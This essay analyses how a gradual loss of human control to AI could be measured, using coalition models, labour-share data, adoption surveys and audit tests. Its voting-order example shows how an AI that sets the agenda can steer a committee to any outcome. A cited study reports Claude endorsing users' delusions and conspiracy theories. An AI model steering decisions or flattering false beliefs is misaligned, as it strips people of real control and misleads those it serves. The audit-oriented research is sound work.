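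## How a slow loss of influence could be measured

People can't stop a slow loss of influence unless they notice it. Suppose a council lets software rank housing applications. Staff save time, the queue moves faster, and nobody records that they have given anything up. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, a June 2026 interview on RAND's website, Benjamin Boudreaux said that losing control might feel like a relief, because decisions would seem to get easier.

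Official records are little help because they list who is authorised to decide, and those people may no longer be making the decisions. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, published a scale of human involvement in military operations. At level four, machines choose and carry out actions within set missions, and people exercise authority earlier, when they design and authorise the system. At level five, people no longer exercise judgement at the point of action, although the same general could be in command as at level four.

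Good results can also hide the loss. If the housing queue gets shorter, tenants will be satisfied whether or not the council can still change the ranking. The loss becomes visible only when someone wants a different outcome. A newly elected council might try to put families with disabled children first and find that neither its staff nor the supplier knows how to alter the software. The council would have lost control earlier, perhaps while tenants were satisfied.

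### Counting who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose tracking which groups of decision-makers can get their way. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into one decision. A *decisive coalition* is a group that can settle a question if its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is *minimal* if it would stop being decisive if any member left. On a five-seat committee that votes by majority, four members who agree are decisive, but they would still be a majority if one left, so the minimal coalitions are the groups of three.

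The model has three measures. The distribution of decisive coalitions describes which groups can decide which questions. Minimal coalition size is the fewest members needed to settle a question. Composition describes who those members are, including how many are people and how many are AI systems.

Suppose a five-seat committee approves building plans and replaces its members with AI systems one at a time. Five members can form ten different groups of three.

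| AI members | Minimal coalitions of people only | Mixed | Of AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first replacement makes the biggest difference. Four of the five members are still human, but the number of three-member majorities people can form on their own falls from ten to four. With two AI members, all three people have to agree to win without an AI vote. With three, the AI members have a majority of their own, so the two remaining people can't win without an AI vote.

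The table assumes that AI members vote independently. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that if a few companies and models dominate, a few systems may in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make. Suppose the committee's two AI members run on the same model and always vote alike. They need only one person's vote for a majority, while the three people must all agree to outvote them. If everyone else votes by coin toss, a member of an all-human committee can change the result 37.5% of the time. On the mixed committee, each person can do so 25% of the time and the AI pair 75%.

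### Three ways to lose a vote

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which AI reduces human influence, and the committee's numbers respond differently to each.

One way to reduce minimal coalition size is to remove people from the committee. If the council automates most of the work and cuts the committee to three members, two are enough for a majority. If it keeps only one member, that person decides alone. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016), a mathematical paper on combining conflicting beliefs, calls such a person a dictator. Minimal coalition size has then fallen from three to one, although the committee is still entirely human.

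Another is giving AI a say, as in the table. This changes who is in the minimal coalitions, but their size stays at three throughout, so an auditor who tracked only size would miss the change.

The third is agenda control. If an AI system picks three building plans out of forty and five people vote on those three, all ten minimal coalitions still consist only of people. Counting seats gives the same result as if the committee had seen all forty plans.

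An AI system could even steer the vote without hiding any options. Suppose the committee chooses between a park, a school and a clinic by voting on two at a time, and the AI sets the order. Two members prefer the park, then the school, then the clinic. Two prefer the school, then the clinic, then the park. The fifth prefers the clinic, then the park, then the school.

| First vote | Second vote | Final choice |
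|---|---|---|
| Park beats school, 3–2 | Clinic beats park, 3–2 | Clinic |
| School beats clinic, 4–1 | Park beats school, 3–2 | Park |
| Clinic beats park, 3–2 | School beats clinic, 4–1 | School |

When a group's preferences run in a circle, an AI that sets the order of the votes can produce any result, even though people cast every vote. Such preferences are a special case, and setting the order usually gives less power than choosing the shortlist.

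To detect agenda control, an auditor has to change which options people see. The council could show the committee all forty plans in a randomly chosen one in twenty cases, and record how often the committee approves a plan that the AI would have left out. Moon and Boudreaux recommend developing tests for whether AI influences the options that reach people, and Boudreaux says they are working on "agency audits" that governments and companies could use when a new model comes out.

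The end state in the model is a single minimal coalition that decides everything. That coalition could be one AI system or one human ruler, so the condition covers both AI and human takeovers. But it isn't always alarming. If five people must decide everything unanimously, the only minimal coalition is all five of them, and each can block any decision. An auditor would also need to check the coalition's size and composition.

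Moon and Boudreaux suggest that governments consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for areas such as elections, the military and critical infrastructure. If people must always be able to form a majority without AI votes, the five-seat committee could have at most two AI members. But the committee would still meet this rule if its three human members approved whatever the AI drafted. Many decisions also have no fixed list of voters. For example, if a finance minister depends on her party and the bond market, someone would have to judge which of them could have stopped her.

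### How often people say no

Boudreaux also suggests simpler trends to watch, including how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision the AI handles.

The override rate is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose an AI system gets 10% of loan applications wrong and a reviewer catches half of the errors, so she overrides 5% of its recommendations. If a better system gets only 2% wrong and she still catches half, her override rate falls to 1%, although she is just as careful. It could also fall to 1% under the old system if she nearly stopped checking. The bank could tell the difference by planting known errors among the recommendations and counting how many she catches.

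A high override rate doesn't prove that people are in control either. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the drug-safety alerts in computerised prescribing systems. Those systems were much simpler than current AI, and many of the alerts were not useful. A doctor who dismisses nearly every warning may be judging each one or may have stopped reading them.

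Whether people override wrong recommendations more often than correct ones is more informative. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline where a fault had made a risk-scoring tool display some incorrect scores. They reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is encouraging evidence that people can keep their own judgement while using such a tool. The study would be worth repeating with staff who have relied on a tool for ten years, since their skills may have faded.

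### Workers' share of income

Governments publish far more data on income than on how often people override AI systems. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put the labour share at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its series began in 1947. This figure excludes farming and covers only businesses, so it isn't directly comparable with the 60% of GDP that Kulveit and colleagues cite.

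Small changes in these figures mean little because the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises them. Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity* reported a record low of 54.1% in May, but by August the first-quarter figure was 53.7%. An earlier bureau release gave 52.8% for the second quarter. Since the bureau now calls 53.0% the lowest on record, it must have revised the 52.8% figure upwards.

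The long decline in US workers' share of GDP is too large to be explained by data revisions, but it started decades before generative AI. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes it to weaker unions and factory jobs moving abroad, and mentions AI only as a possible recent contributor.

According to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), output per hour rose by 2.1% over the year, while hourly compensation rose by 1.0% after inflation. If that gap lasted ten years, the labour share would fall to about 48%, assuming consumer prices and the prices businesses charge rose at the same rate. That would be a large transfer of income to owners, though workers would still receive nearly half.

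The labour share also measures people's earnings, which can differ from their leverage. If an insurer kept all its claims staff on full pay to approve whatever its software decided, the labour share would stay the same, but a strike would no longer stop the insurer from processing claims.

### Firms that use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In late 2025 it asked about use "in producing goods and services", and Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated the share at 11% when weighted by employment, slightly lower than before. The bureau has since reworded the question, and figures published in August 2026 show the share of firms using AI rising from 18% to 22% in eight months. These figures are higher than 11% partly because the wording and weighting differ, but they can be compared with each other.

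Other surveys find much higher numbers. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,473 people who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme for business owners and are unlikely to be typical. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a survey of about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, in which 69% of firms used some form of AI.

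These adoption percentages are not evidence of lost power. A bakery that writes its adverts with a chatbot counts as one user, though it could easily go back to writing them by hand. An insurer also counts as one user if it lets an AI system settle every claim and has dismissed everyone who knew how to do it. Adoption can also increase people's influence, for example when a tenants' group uses AI to find an illegal clause in a lease.

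Answers about what firms do with AI are more useful. In the four-country survey, which ended in January 2026, more than 90% of firms said AI had not affected employment over the previous three years. The executives used AI for about an hour and a half a week on average, and 28% never used it, so they had evidently not handed over much of their own work.

In the Goldman Sachs survey of August 2026, 84% of the owners who used AI said it had not changed their workforce. But the share of users who applied it to financial analysis and planning had risen from 18% in 2024 to 42%, while its use for written marketing had fallen. The hammer company's reliance on AI also spread from routine tasks to planning. An owner who asks for a cash-flow forecast has not delegated the decision, and the survey does not show how many owners simply follow the advice.

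### Research that Claude leads

A figure published by Anthropic comes closer to measuring delegation. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February.

This is a very fast change in work that affects how capable later AI systems will be. But people still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. The 26% would be the same whether supervisors redirected projects every morning or only signed them off at the end. It would help to know how often supervisors stopped or changed a project that Claude led, and whether the staff could finish it without Claude. An AI company is also an unusual employer, so its figure is a poor guide to delegation in a hospital or a tax office.

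### A million and a half conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on individuals. It examines 1.5 million conversations on the consumer version of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic when they did the study, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The study defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has a satellite map is not disempowered by that loss. Because a transcript rarely shows what a person values, the study mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a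 more capable one graded the rest from none to severe.

Severe potential for disempowerment was rare. The rate for distorted beliefs, as when Claude confirmed somebody's delusion, was 0.076%, or about 1 conversation in 1,300. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives a rate of about 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions, which include letting Claude make many personal decisions. At 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would be severe cases of distorted beliefs.

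The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. Some people had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Others had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

The risk varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried moderate or severe risk, compared with roughly 5% of those about healthcare and under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

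Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The share also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people discussed does not fully explain the increase. But the people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

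Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, though less often when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. This fits Oberman's assumption that people who rely on an adviser tend to rate it highly. Developers who trained AI on such ratings alone might unintentionally encourage dependence. But in a separate test on 360 invented prompts, selecting the answers that one of Anthropic's training models rated highest did not change the rate of disempowering answers much.

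The rates are rough, partly because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation and so missed anyone who regretted a message but never told Claude. The AI grader was within one level of human graders more than 95% of the time, but that is lenient on a four-level scale. The sample also covers only one week of one company's product. Anthropic stresses that most of AI's influence on people's personal decisions is helpful.

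The study is also about individuals, whereas gradual disempowerment is mainly about institutions. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the two could connect if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone. If the people in those teams defer too much to the AI, more and more of society's work would express values those people do not hold, though the study's data do not test this.

### What would count as evidence

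The table lists some tests that a government or a large company could run to find out whether people can still change a result.

| Test | Supports the slow-loss account | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Plant known errors in AI recommendations | Reviewers catch fewer each year | Reviewers still catch them after years of use |
| Give a committee the full list of options | It often picks something the AI had left out | It rarely does |
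| Switch the AI off for a week | Staff cannot do the essential work | Staff take over with modest delays |
| Follow a policy after a change of government | New ministers change automated decisions less than their predecessors could | They change them as much as before |
| Compare strikes before and after automation | Similar strikes win fewer concessions | Workers win as much as before |

One bad reading would prove little, since a week without AI might go badly because the computers were old, and a strike might fail because the union was divided. If people are slowly losing influence, several readings should worsen together, in many institutions, and stay bad after people try to reverse the decline. Even that pattern could be a false alarm, like those ecologists get from early-warning signals for lakes.

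The strongest evidence against the account would be that people used AI heavily and kept their influence. For example, AI might do most office work by 2035 while elections still changed budgets as much as they do today and ministries still passed tests of working without AI. Supporters could reply that the loss was still hidden, so they would need to say beforehand which results would change their minds. Low adoption would be much weaker evidence, because it would not show what happens when people delegate more.

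Most of these tests also need a baseline. If a bank starts planting errors only after its reviewers have stopped checking, it can't find out how many they used to catch.
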